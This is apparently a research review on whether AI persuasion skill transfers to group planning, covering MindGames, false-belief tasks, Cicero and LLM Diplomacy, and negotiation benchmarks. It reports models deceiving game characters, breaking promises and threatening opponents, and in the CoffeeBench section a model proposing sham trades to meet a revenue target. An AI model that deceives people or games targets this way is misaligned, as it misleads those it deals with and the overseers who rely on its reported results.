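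This matters for forecasts because a company could easily fix the habit by instructing its agent to find out what each committee member knows and wants before making any case, or by writing software that enforces that order. The agent might still not recognise when it has learned enough. In MindGames it needs to learn about nine facts and three values, whereas nobody can list in advance everything that might matter to the treasurer.

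Nobody appears to have published MindGames results for a model released in 2026. This is a serious gap because models have become much better at long tasks since o3. A model that can finish a week's software work should be able to plan eight messages, so a general weakness at planning would be a poor explanation if the newest models still lost the hidden game. If they won it easily, o3's failure would reflect a limitation that later models had overcome.

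### Creating beliefs without talking

A somewhat newer model did well on a task that requires planning but no conversation. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the Sally test, which asks a model where Sally will look for her marble. They put the model in the scene and asked it to give Sally a false belief.

The model controls who is in which room and where the objects are. One goal, from the instructions for human participants, is for Olivia to be in the cafeteria and the laptop in reception, while Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room. The solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop into the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and only then move the laptop to reception. If the laptop were moved before she left, Olivia would see it go and know it was no longer in the break room. Harder tasks combine two or three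 such goals, or require one character to be wrong about what another thinks. Slater and colleagues set each of 120 goals in five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception, for a total of 600 tasks.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, completed about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, who completed 64%. Its entire lead came from tasks whose goal included a false belief, where it succeeded 80% of the time and people succeeded 55% of the time. When the goal included only true beliefs, GPT-5 and people performed about equally well (88% and 89%).

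Slater and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that models were better at creating true beliefs than false ones, since deception is the more worrying use of the skill. The result is only slightly reassuring for GPT-5, whose success rate fell by eight points when the goal included a false belief, compared with about 34 for people.

GPT-5's success rate also varied more across the five settings than people's did, with a standard deviation of about five points compared with one. The goals were the same in a hotel as at a wedding, so a model reasoning only about who saw what should have done equally well in both.

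The human comparison also has weaknesses. The 40 participants came from an online recruitment site and had to pass two practice tasks first. They dragged pictures around a screen, while the models worked in text. People did unexpectedly badly in a text-only pilot, so the size of GPT-5's lead probably depends on the interface.

The most important limit is that the characters go wherever the model sends them, do nothing on their own initiative, and believe only what they have seen. A real treasurer sent to the cafeteria just before somebody moved the accounts might refuse to go, or wonder why they were sent. The model also starts with complete information about who is in every room, and therefore about what each character believes, so the task is closer to the revealed version of MindGames than to the hidden one.

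### Answering questions and acting on the answers

Slater and colleagues also tested whether models that answer questions about beliefs correctly can create those beliefs. For each goal, they generated a story in which the goal is met, then asked the model where everyone and everything was and what each character believed. The model passed only if it answered every question correctly. The table covers the 440 tasks that included a false belief and leaves out two older Claude models, which almost never succeeded at acting. The last two columns give the success rate at acting separately for tasks where the model passed the questions and tasks where it failed them.

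| Model | Passed by acting | Passed by answering | Acting, where answers were right | Acting, where answers were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% | 82% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 81% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 81% | 38% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 84% | 36% | 23% |

The models' order at acting is the reverse of their order at answering questions. The answering scores are too close together for their order to mean much, but nobody could have predicted from them that GPT-5 would be by far the best at acting. GPT-5 also succeeded on most of the tasks where it had answered a question wrongly. Slater and colleagues can't explain this, though they suggest that it may be because developers increasingly train models to act as agents. Acting may also be easier because the model can choose a simple route to the goal, whereas the questions are about events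 that someone else arranged.

A model can also identify what someone believes but fail to predict what they will do. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) measured this in three small open models. In one set of stories, Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified what a character knew 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted the character's behaviour only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50%. A model like this might identify that a resident hasn't heard that the committee has changed rooms, but still predict that the resident will go to the new room.

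Reminding the model of the character's state of mind raised its score for predicting behaviour to 63.2%, so much of the failure came from not using information it already had. Giving the model a related question with its answer brought that score to 66.0%, but lowered its score for evaluating what the character did from 26.2% to 14.0%.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible reasons for a gap between knowing about minds and acting on that knowledge. The model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but not use it unprompted, or it may represent what others believe without connecting this to its choice of action. The effect of reminders favours the second reason, as do o1-preview's wins when it had to choose between asking and disclosing. A more direct test would be to alter a model's internal representation of another player's beliefs during a game and see whether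 its moves change.

But prompts can improve a score for other reasons. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models play an employee who decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk. A computerised employer decides whether to inspect, adapting to what the employee seems likely to do. When GPT-4.1 had to predict the employer's move before choosing its own, its average payoff rose from 18.5 points a round to 27.8, about the human level. Gemini 2.0 Flash also improved, from 14.2 to 22.4, even though most of its predictions were wrong. Players who changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so some of the gain may have come from being harder to predict rather than from understanding the opponent.

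GPT-5 matched people in this game without the special prompt, and beat them at a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent's depth of reasoning varied. Sohail and colleagues found that it adjusted its own reasoning to the opponent's. This is some evidence that newer language models use a model of the other player without being reminded to, at least when they only have to predict a simple program's next move.

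### From one target to a committee

Both o3 and GPT-5 had no trouble using information about other minds once they had it. o3 could choose the right facts for a target whose knowledge and values it could read, and GPT-5 could arrange a series of events to produce a belief. o3 failed when it had to discover the target's knowledge and values for itself, and Slater and colleagues' task did not test whether GPT-5 would do better. A dog-owning resident who gave such a model good notes on all nine committee members might get good advice about what to tell each of them, but relying on the model to find out what should be in the notes would be riskier.

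This weakness is narrower than the two-ability view predicts, since o3 lacked only part of the skill of modelling people. The way o1-preview improved also suggests that the missing part may be a habit an agent could learn from a simple rule, as we would expect if planning is persuasion plus general planning. However, the studies undermine the use of a persuasion score as evidence that a model will find out what it needs to know. o3 persuaded people at least as well as humans did, but it did much worse than they did when the target volunteered nothing.

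How much that matters depends on how talkative the committee is. Neighbours often say what worries them without being asked, and o3 had similar help from its human targets. Members holding out for a better offer won't volunteer that information.

Withholding facts is also harder in a group. The persuader in MindGames wins because the target never hears about B's advantages, but committee members talk to each other, and one who already knows about B could tell the rest. A planner therefore has to think about what each member will hear from the others, and when. Slater and colleagues test something closer to this, since their harder goals, like Linch's coup, depend on what one person believes about another's beliefs. GPT-5 did about as well on these goals as on goals about a single character's beliefs, but the characters never told each other what they knew.

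## Whether talk or strategy wins games of Diplomacy

The characters in Slater and colleagues' tasks never spoke to each other. Diplomacy players talk before almost every move, but they can also play in silence, so researchers can compare the two versions to see how much talking contributes. The best-known Diplomacy agent won most of its games against people, although its attempts to persuade them succeeded half as often as their attempts to persuade each other. This suggests that planning across people is not mostly persuasion.

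### How Cicero turned plans into messages

That agent is Cicero, which Meta built in 2022. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes its two main parts, a strategy engine that decided what to do and a language model that wrote the messages. The language model was small even then, with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The team trained it on 40,408 online games in which people had sent each other 12.9 million messages.

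Each turn started with a prediction. A model trained to imitate human players read the board and Cicero's conversation with, say, England, and estimated how likely England was to give each possible set of orders. But England might be lying, so the engine also considered what England stood to gain. It assumed that each player *i* chooses the probabilities π that maximise

*u*(π) − λ × KL(π, τ)

where *u* is the value the player expects, τ is the imitation model's estimate, and KL measures how far π departs from τ. The number λ sets how much weight the engine gives to typical human behaviour.

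If the other players' moves are held fixed, the engine multiplies the imitation model's probability for each option by *e* to the power of the option's value divided by λ, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose England has promised to leave the Channel, and the imitation model gives an 80% chance that it leaves and a 20% chance that it attacks. If attacking is worth 0.1 more to England than leaving, the predicted chance of an attack rises to about 40% when λ is 0.1 and to 65% when λ is 0.05. With a very large λ, it stays near 20%. The real system repeated this calculation for all the players until their predicted moves were consistent with each other.

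When a player promised a move, Cicero raised its estimate of how likely that move was, and it lowered the estimate if the player had a strong incentive to break the promise. It therefore never had to determine whether a particular message was a lie.

The engine also had to allow for who had heard what. If Cicero and Italy had agreed in private to attack Austria, Cicero had to predict Austria's orders on the assumption that Austria didn't know. It did this by making a separate prediction for each player, based only on its conversation with that player. A resident who is discussing the dog bylaw with nine committee members also has to keep track of what each of them has heard.

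Cicero then chose the orders that did best against these predictions, with a slight preference for orders consistent with what it had said. It also picked a desired move for each player it was talking to, choosing the one that helped Cicero most among the moves that player was reasonably likely to make.

The language model then wrote a message to fit these two plans, one for Cicero and one for the other player. If Cicero planned to enter Bulgaria with the other player's support, the model might write a request for that support. Several filters then checked the message, some of them for nonsense or contradictions with the plans. Another predicted what everyone would do after reading the message, and rejected it if Cicero would be worse off, for example because it warned an enemy of an attack. Cicero repeated this process every time it sent or received a message, and submitted its latest plan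 when time ran out.

Expert players rated unfiltered messages that Cicero's language model wrote for 126 positions. When the model was given a plan, 93% of its messages matched what Cicero intended to do, compared with 83% when it was given the board but no plan.

So the strategy engine did most of the reasoning about the other players, and the language model mainly put its conclusions into words. Bakhtin and colleagues also acknowledge that Cicero considered only how a conversation would affect the current turn, not how a message might change a relationship over the rest of the game. It also couldn't choose to ask a question in order to get useful information. Cicero coordinated several players at once, but it did not plan a series of conversations over time.

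### Cicero against people

Meta entered Cicero anonymously in 40 games of an online league between August and October 2022. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, and its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. Seven equally good players would each average about 14%. Cicero ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. One player briefly suspected a bot, but this did not expose Cicero. The league allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn, which Bakhtin and colleagues think made Cicero's mistakes less noticeable.

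These results do not show whether Cicero won by talking or by playing well. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues tested this in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). They first ran 180 games with copies of Cicero in all seven seats. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. In 60 games the three wrote normally, in 60 only their messages about moves got through, and in 60 they sent random messages from old games.

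What the players said made almost no difference to their results. The most useful kind of message, about moves only, added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

This test may understate the value of talking to people. Copies of Cicero use the same strategy engine, so they can probably predict each other fairly well without exchanging messages. People don't use that engine, so Cicero might learn something about a person's plans from their messages that it couldn't have worked out from the board.

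Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore also ran 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero in the remaining seats. They paid the players at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Before each round of negotiation, the people entered their planned moves, and the researchers took Cicero's from its records. They counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the other player made a suggested move that had not been in their original plan.

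| Persuader | Persuadee | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 21.1% |
| Cicero | Human | 10.9% |
| Human | Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 7.0% |

Cicero nevertheless won 20 of the 24 games. Copies of it held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. It also did better than people who played the same country. As Austria it finished with an average of 7.9 centres, compared with 1.0 for people, and as Turkey with 6.9, compared with 1.1. The gap was small for Italy, where Cicero averaged 4.1 and people averaged 3.9.

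Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero won through strategy and had not mastered communication. The first conclusion seems right, because Cicero was the less successful persuader and so can't have won by persuading better. The second is less certain, because Cicero's messages may have failed for reasons other than their quality.

Unlike the players in Meta's league, these players knew they were facing a bot, and they became good at spotting it. They judged 14.4% of Cicero's messages to be lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Yet software that checked messages against moves found broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Only about half of the broken commitments it flagged were real, but its results give no sign that Cicero lied more than people did. People also lied to Cicero more than to each other.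 An equally good human persuader might have done no better if everyone had taken them for a machine.

Cicero may also have scored lower because it suggested moves that it thought the other player was already likely to make. If the player had already planned the move, the suggestion couldn't count as persuasion, however useful the agreement was to both of them.

A better test would have had Cicero play without sending messages, among people who could still talk to each other. We know that an agent can win without being especially persuasive, but without that test we don't know how much Cicero's messages helped it against people.

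### Strategy includes reading people

Cicero's skill outside conversation was partly social. Its engine predicted what six other players would do, given their interests and what they had been told, which any organiser of a group also has to do. It also won partly by calculating which attacks would succeed, which has little to do with social skill.

Players still have to read each other in no-press Diplomacy, where they can't exchange messages. Meta built another agent, Diplodocus, for this version of the game. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the expert player Markus Zijlstra, who also worked on Cicero, recalls playing Austria against it. Diplodocus moved into an Austrian home centre early in the game, which players in no-press games would often take as an act of war. Other players can thus read intent into a move, and a player who ignores this may make an enemy by accident.

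This kind of prediction is still hard for recent language models. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models could predict the next position of the whole board from records of human games without messages. A small model they trained on such records got the board exactly right 65% of the time when given every player's orders, but only 21% when given one player's.

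Predictions were least accurate in the phases when units move and fight, where the trained model's accuracy fell from 31% to 2%. That is about as accurate as assuming that the other six players would do nothing. GPT-6-Sol, without special training, scored 1.4%. The test is harsh because getting one unit wrong makes the whole prediction wrong, and people would fail it most of the time too. It is more revealing that larger models and longer histories helped little, and that models which knew only their own orders were too optimistic about their plans.

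An organiser who can't predict the other members will also tend to be overconfident about a plan, however well each conversation goes.

### General models with and without messages

Cicero's builders designed and trained it only for Diplomacy. Duffy and colleagues instead tested ordinary language models, the kind that persuasion experiments use. Each model played France in 20 full-press games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a weaker model with 24 billion parameters. The games stopped in 1925. France earned a point for each year it survived and each centre it held, so surviving to the end with just its three original centres would score about 28. The 12 models that Duffy and colleagues list scored between 29.4 (Gemma 3 12B) and 41.2 (OpenAI's o3).

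These scores had a correlation of 0.651 with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. We would expect such a correlation if general capability drove success in the game, but with only 12 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. There were also large exceptions. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest Arena rating of the 12 but scored 38.1, ahead of the much higher-rated Qwen3-235B at 35.4.

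Some of the differences between models had nothing to do with social skill. Weaker models often left their units standing still. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions to demand attacks and discourage waiting, Devstral-Small started using its armies, and its wins as France rose from 3 games in 10 to 9 in 10, though it had become no better at talking.

The most direct evidence about talk comes from comparing the two highest scorers, o3 and Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In full-press games, where players can exchange messages, o3 finished only 0.65 points ahead (p = 0.79). When Duffy and colleagues ran the same benchmark without messages, o3 led by 3.1 points (p = 0.021).

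They suggest that o3's friendships held it back. Other players usually turn against a country as its army grows, but they stayed on good terms with o3 even when it was large. If o3 was reluctant to take territory from players it had befriended, it would have been freer to attack if it had not talked to them.

The result may also be chance. The two leads don't differ significantly from each other, even though only one of them is statistically significant. The p-values imply standard errors of about 1.3 points without messages and 2.4 with them. The lead changed by 2.45 points, and the standard error of that change is about 2.8 (the square root of 1.3² + 2.4²). If messages had no effect on o3's lead, a change at least this large would still happen by chance about four times in ten.

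If the change is real, talking may have helped Kimi-K2 rather than hurt o3, since either would narrow the gap. In one game, Kimi-K2, playing France, threatened Devstral-Small's Italy with war unless it withdrew two armies. Italy complied fully, but France invaded anyway.

In another game, Kimi-K2 was itself persuaded to give up territory. It was playing Turkey, and o3, as Russia, demanded Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire. Kimi-K2 could have defended itself but gave up the city, and two years later it had lost its last centre. Before the end it agreed to disband its remaining unit and passed on what it knew about Italy's plans. Talk clearly won territory here, but a human player would be unlikely to give in so easily, so the game is as much evidence of Kimi-K2's weakness as of o3's persuasiveness.

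### When the better talker does worse

Another set of games gives some support to the idea that friendliness has a downside. In *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), six models played a four-agent version of Diplomacy with and without negotiation. The researchers also had a language model read 1,864 messages from a six-agent version and work out how often other players accepted each model's proposals.

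| Model | Supply centres without messages | Supply centres with messages | Proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 | 10 | 67% |
| o1-preview | 15 | 11 | 48% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 7 | 8 | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | 16 | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 5 | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 17 | 37% |

OpenAI's o1 was by far the most successful at getting its proposals accepted, but it lost the most when negotiation was allowed. GPT-4o won with the most centres, even though others accepted its proposals least often.

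In Yao and colleagues' games, o1 gave fewer orders when it could negotiate, but a larger share of them succeeded. The success rate of its moves rose from 70% to 85%, and that of its attacks from 44% to 83%. Yao and colleagues think that heavy social interaction disrupts the reasoning of models that otherwise plan well, but these results fit that explanation poorly, because a confused player should make more mistakes. They look more like the results of a player who had agreed not to attack most of its neighbours.

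The messages support the same conclusion. For every message from o1 that encouraged conflict, about nine encouraged peace, and almost all of its proposals offered something to both sides. Such proposals are easy to accept, so a high acceptance rate may mean that o1 asked for little.

These results are reported without margins of error, and a player can lose several centres in a single unlucky war, so the ranking could easily change in a second set of games. They still illustrate a problem with using agreement to score persuasion in a group, because people can agree to something that doesn't bring the organiser's goal closer.

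Promises are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Duffy and colleagues had a language model check whether four of their players kept their promises. Kimi-K2 broke the largest share (51%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash the smallest (35%), yet their game scores were only about a point apart. All four broke promises to attack or actively support much more often than promises to stay out of the way. Some of the broken promises were probably mistakes, because the game rejected 6% to 14% of the benchmarked models' orders as invalid.

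### Persuasion scores and game scores

None of this shows whether the models that persuade best in a separate test also win the most games. Duffy and colleagues came close to finding out, because they ran a persuasion test inside Diplomacy. They set up a position in 1920 in which all six other countries regarded Turkey as an enemy. The model playing Turkey had one round of negotiation to improve their opinion of it. It succeeded with a country if that country's rating of Turkey rose from "enemy" to at least "unfriendly".

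Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 did best, while GPT-4.1-mini hardly changed anyone's rating. Lying and sincere apology worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, which had almost no effect. Hackenburg and colleagues found nearly the opposite with people, for whom supplying facts worked best. But Mistral-Small played all six persuadees, so the result may only reflect how one small model behaves. A change of rating is also weak evidence of influence, because no persuadee had to make a move in the game.

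None of these three models is among the 12 with published game scores, so we can't compare the two rankings, but smaller relatives of two of them are. Gemini 2.5 Flash came third in the game with 39.5 and GPT-4.1-nano came ninth with 32.3, the same order as their larger relatives in the persuasion test. Two pairs are far too few to support a claim about transfer, and general capability would explain the pattern just as well.

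The missing comparison between game and persuasion rankings would be cheap. Testing a model in 20 games cost Duffy and colleagues between $15 and $250. Running all 12 models tested in the game through the persuasion test, preferably with several different models as the targets of persuasion, would give a first estimate of whether the two rankings agree. Adding each model's score in conversations with real people would be more useful.

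Games between humans give limited evidence about what kind of talk helps. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label messages from a large set of online games for eight tactics, then compared each player's tactics in a game year with the supply centres they gained or lost.

All eight tactics correlated with gaining centres, but weakly. The highest correlation was 0.24, for discussing specific moves, followed by 0.20 for building rapport. Reasoning, apologies and sharing information about other players were each at about 0.18, and talking about personal thoughts and feelings was lowest at 0.13. The highest correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation in gains (0.24²). A statistical model using the tactics and message length correctly predicted whether a player would succeed about 61% of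 the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

These results may not be effects of the tactics. People who used one tactic a lot generally wrote more of everything, and players who care enough to write long messages probably also spend more time on their moves. Li and colleagues found that eventual winners used more of the tactics than losers even when they held the same number of centres, so success on the board isn't the whole explanation. But an unusually committed player would still show the same pattern.

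Discussing moves came first, though, which fits the results of Wongkamjan and colleagues' games between copies of Cicero, where messages only about moves did at least as well as full conversation. Much of the useful talk in Diplomacy seems to be coordination, in which two players who already want to cooperate agree on who moves where. Persuasion experiments hardly measure this, because the people being persuaded have nothing to coordinate.

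Li and colleagues also found that language models negotiate in a different style from people, and that further training on human messages made their style more human. This would help an agent blend in but not necessarily win, since Cicero learned its style from human messages and still persuaded people less often than people persuaded each other.

### Training on the game

Researchers can also look for transfer by training a model. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-235B on full-press Diplomacy at a cost of about $30,000. The model earned 1 point for each supply centre it gained and lost 1 for each it gave up, with a small bonus for holding more centres than at the start. It also earned 0.02 points for each message it sent before moving.

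The reward for sending a message didn't depend on its content, so 50 useless messages earned the same reward as capturing a centre. A model trained this way might learn to negotiate well or just to send a lot of messages. Only one of the two training runs that Yan and colleagues studied improved the model's play.

The researchers were mainly interested in how the model's behaviour changed during the successful run. Two of the clearest changes were in how often it asked questions to gather intelligence and how often it spoke as Napoleon, using imperial titles. When the researchers added some of what they had learned to an untrained model's instructions, its game score rose by 14.2%. As with o1-preview in MindGames, a few sentences of instruction could supply part of the missing skill.

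The trained model would be ideal for testing whether practice at influencing a group improves one-shot persuasion. Researchers could have it and the original model talk to people about a policy, then compare how much each changes people's views. The reverse test would start with a model trained to persuade and see whether it won more centres. Yan and colleagues' failed run is a reason to repeat the training several times before drawing conclusions from either test.

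### From the board to a committee

Diplomacy tests social planning better than a conversation with one person does, because success depends on what several players do together. But some of its rules make planning easier than it would be on a committee.

Diplomacy players can all see the whole board, and they know that everyone else wants supply centres. That makes the game more like the revealed version of MindGames than the hidden one, where o3 failed. The resident who wants a dog bylaw doesn't know in advance what the treasurer wants. In Duffy and colleagues' games, the model also received a list of its units' legal moves, whereas the delegates at the Constitutional Convention had to invent the plan that won.

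The game also carries out every order exactly as written, and reveals all of them minutes after the players made their promises. If France promised to support Germany and didn't, Germany finds out straight away. On a committee, a member who promised to speak for the bylaw might offer only one half-hearted sentence in its favour, and if the ballot is secret, nobody else will know how they voted. An AI that manages alliances well in Diplomacy might manage them badly when it can't tell who kept their word.

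The game is harder in other ways. Only one player can win outright, so every alliance eventually becomes a threat. A committee can often find a deal that satisfies all its members, as the small and large states did with the electoral college, and its members have less reason to expect betrayal.

The most important difference is that a Diplomacy player can make gains without talking. Each country has armies, and a player with good tactics can take territory from people who would never have agreed to give it up. Cicero's success shows how far good tactics can take a player. The resident has nothing like an army and can get five votes only through persuasion, trades or control of the agenda. Results from Diplomacy therefore probably understate how much talk matters on a committee, and we shouldn't conclude from Cicero that a poor persuader could run a successful campaign for the bylaw.

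The choice of opponents adds another difficulty. Only the studies of Cicero measured how an AI did against people. Duffy and colleagues' models faced weak models that gave in to threats, and beating six of those may require little diplomacy. In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 controls all seven states in a variant set in ancient China. Such games can show how copies of one model treat each other, but not how the model compares with others or how people would respond to it.

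Researchers could use Cicero to separate the effects of talk and strategy. They could keep its strategy engine, replace its 2.7-billion-parameter language model with one that out-persuades expert humans, and enter the original, the modified version and a silent version in games against people. All three would be equally good at tactics, so any lasting difference in supply centres would come from what they said and how people responded. If the more persuasive version did no better than the original, that would be stronger evidence than any of these studies provides that skill in one-to-one persuasion adds little to planning across a group, at least in a war game.

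## Whether negotiation and group-game scores follow persuasion scores

Negotiation benchmarks and group games are a better place than Diplomacy to look for a link between persuading one person and getting results from several, because a Diplomacy player can take territory by force, while a negotiator gets only what others agree to give. Most of these tests don't measure how well the same models persuade people, so the evidence for a link is indirect. They are more useful for showing what a persuasion score doesn't measure.

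### Asking and refusing

Even in a two-player game, persuading is only one side of negotiation. In *AREG*, Sakhawat and Sadab (2026) had language models try to get money out of each other. Models that were good at getting money were only slightly better than the rest at keeping it (a correlation of 0.33).

In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) ran the game again, with 15 models playing 1,049 games. One model, the holder, starts with $100 and may give money away, but is instructed to keep as much as possible. The other, the requester, has ten messages to raise money for a good cause, without threats or deception. Every model played both roles against every other model, so the researchers could estimate how much each side affected the result.

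How much money changed hands depended mostly on which model held it, which accounted for 47% of the variation. Which model asked for it accounted for only 2%, and nearly all the rest was variation between games with the same two players. Three holders gave away almost nothing, and two that the researchers had trained for persuasion gave away a lot, but with all five removed, the holder still accounted for 22% of the variation and the asker for 4%.

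Different appeals didn't help requesters raise more money either. In half the games, they raised money for one person in need, and in the other half for a group. They named a particular person in 80% of their messages when raising money for one person and 44% when raising it for a group, but collected about the same amount ($19.80 and $22.02).

A requester that could choose whom to ask would have had a large advantage. DeepSeek-R1, the best requester, collected an average of $32. Mistral-Nemo gave away an average of $43, more than any other holder except the two specially trained models. An average requester that always asked Mistral-Nemo would therefore have collected more than the best requester did across all holders. But the game sets the pairings on a fixed schedule, so it can't show whether any model would choose well.

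Requester and holder win rates were almost uncorrelated (0.14), although with 15 models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.40 to 0.61. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the stronger requesters but gave away 30% of its money as a holder. In the dog bylaw campaign, when a resident asks the treasurer for a vote, the treasurer may ask for something in return, such as a higher cleaning charge for dog owners, and the resident has to know when to refuse.

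Holders that refused the first request usually lost the least (the rank correlation between initial refusal and total losses was −0.73). Sakhawat and Sadab found that successful holders asked for proof more often than they refused outright, so refusal may not be the only good defence.

The holders were told to keep the money. Some models probably follow such instructions more strictly than others, which may explain part of the holders' importance. Sadab and colleagues did not try a neutral instruction. Most committee members have not been told to resist, so the person asking might matter more with them.

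### One deal for several parties

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) uses a game that is closer to the dog bylaw, adapted from an exercise for teaching negotiation. Six parties discuss a project such as an airport and have to settle five issues with three to five options each, which makes 720 possible deals. Each party has secret scores for the options and a minimum total that it will accept. A deal passes if at least five parties reach their minimum, including the one proposing the project and the one paying for it. About 55 deals pass, so a random proposal would succeed about 8% of the time.

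When GPT-4 played all six parties with the best set of instructions, they reached a passing deal in 81% of games and one that satisfied everybody in 33%. Those instructions told each party to work out what the others wanted, and without that step the parties reached a passing deal in only 60% of games. With another version of the instructions, the share fell from 45% to 28% when the parties no longer had to plan their next moves. Each version had only 20 games, so either drop could be due to chance. But GPT-3.5's share of passing deals also fell, from 20% to zero, without the step of working out what the others wanted.

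On the two-ability view, a persuasion score misses two skills, working out preferences and planning ahead, and both seem to have helped here. However, the same model played every party, so the success rate describes the group as a whole. A party that misread the others might still have reached a deal because the others were willing to compromise. When Abdelnabi and colleagues mixed the models, GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 in the same role, but GPT-4 is the stronger model and would probably have done better at most tasks.

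*SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026) uses a trading game that also requires investment. Players exchange resources, convert them into other resources, and bid secretly for colonies and technologies that bring benefits later. Trades are binding and can leave both sides better off. Stronger models generally did better, though GLM-4.7 did badly despite being fairly recent.

The models tended to be polite and passive. In one example, a player held a scarce token that several others wanted, but accepted the first reasonable offer without making a counteroffer or mentioning that someone else was interested. A researcher who read only that conversation would see nothing wrong with it. The player's mistake was to ignore what one buyer's interest meant for the deal with another, which is a failure of planning rather than persuasion. Feng and colleagues give examples of this but don't report how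 often it happened, and their tournament between models had only 20 games.

The researchers found a similar problem across turns. Some players made a sensible choice each turn but never bought anything early that would produce more later, and they had too little left to turn into points at the end.

### Deals that have to pay off

An agreement is of little use if it doesn't produce the intended result. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates six countries that negotiate tariffs and shares of each other's trade once a year for five years. An exporter may promise more than it can produce, and a country that gives one supplier a larger share has less left for the others. Each country's final score combines growth, inflation, unemployment, its trade balance and whether it met its trade targets.

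| Agent | Proposals accepted | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 |
| Fixed rules | 35% | 46.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, told to reason step by step | 75% | 57.1 |
| The same, with a memory of earlier talks | 80% | 60.2 |
| TACTIC, which also models opponents, plans, and learns from past deals | 85% | 68.8 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that the rate of agreement is a poor guide to results. The table gives only limited support for this, because the five agents rank in the same order in both columns.

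The last three agents offer a more telling comparison because they all use GPT-4o-mini. They would probably have similar scores in a short persuasion test, yet their results differ by almost 12 points. Much of TACTIC's lead came from remembering what had happened to earlier deals. Over 20 successive games, its score rose from 58 to 73, while a version that started each game afresh reached only 65. A persuasion score for the underlying model can't predict an improvement that comes from the software around it. But Kong and colleagues designed both TACTIC and the test, so TACTIC may suit this game better than other games.

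Newer models differ widely even with the same software. In Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues' (2026) *CoffeeBench*, AI models run two farms, two roasters and two retailers that trade coffee for 90 simulated days. The model under test runs one roaster and tries to make as much money as possible, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 also did best as the roaster, with an average net income of $15,925, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $14,369 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $5,577. Three of the eight models made less than a simple rule-based program, which made $3,163.

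A bargaining test would have picked out Sonnet but could easily have missed Astra, because the two leaders succeeded in different ways. Sonnet offered farmers an average of 15% less than they asked, compared with 2% to 9% less for the other models. Farmers rejected more of Sonnet's offers, but they also lowered their prices, and Sonnet paid about $4 a kilogram when others paid $5 to $7. Astra paid more for its beans than Sonnet, but it sold more coffee, at high prices, and wrote a program that handled much of its routine trading.

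Sugiura and colleagues ran each model only three times, so the order of the top two could change with more runs. Sonnet also had the advantage of negotiating with copies of itself, whose reactions it may have predicted more easily.

In a separate 30-day experiment, both roasters had a revenue target higher than any model had reached without a target. Astra proposed that the two firms sell each other coffee at absurd prices so that both could record the revenue. These trades went ahead in all three runs when the other roaster was Kimi K3.1 Pro or another Astra, in two of three with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and in none with Sonnet. As in the fundraising game, the result depended heavily on who received the request. Like the coup plotter, an organiser who needs a partner for a dubious scheme has to know who would agree before revealing it.

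Older models did not always start negotiations themselves. An earlier version of *CoffeeBench* found that stronger models contacted other firms to negotiate, while weaker ones mostly reacted to what other firms did. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes kept reasoning coherently but did nothing for long periods. This weakness would not appear in a persuasion experiment, where the model is given someone to persuade.

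### Games with hidden roles

In some games, players also don't know who is on whose side. In *Who's the Impostor?*, Fu had nine models play 90,720 four-player games. Three players receive the same secret word, and the fourth, the impostor, receives a related one. All four describe their words and then vote on who the impostor is.

A model's position in the network of votes correlated strongly with how well it formed coalitions (about 0.87). Some of that correlation may exist only because both measures reflect how the players voted. Accuracy at spotting the impostor correlated less clearly with success (about 0.61), and that result could be chance (p = 0.17).

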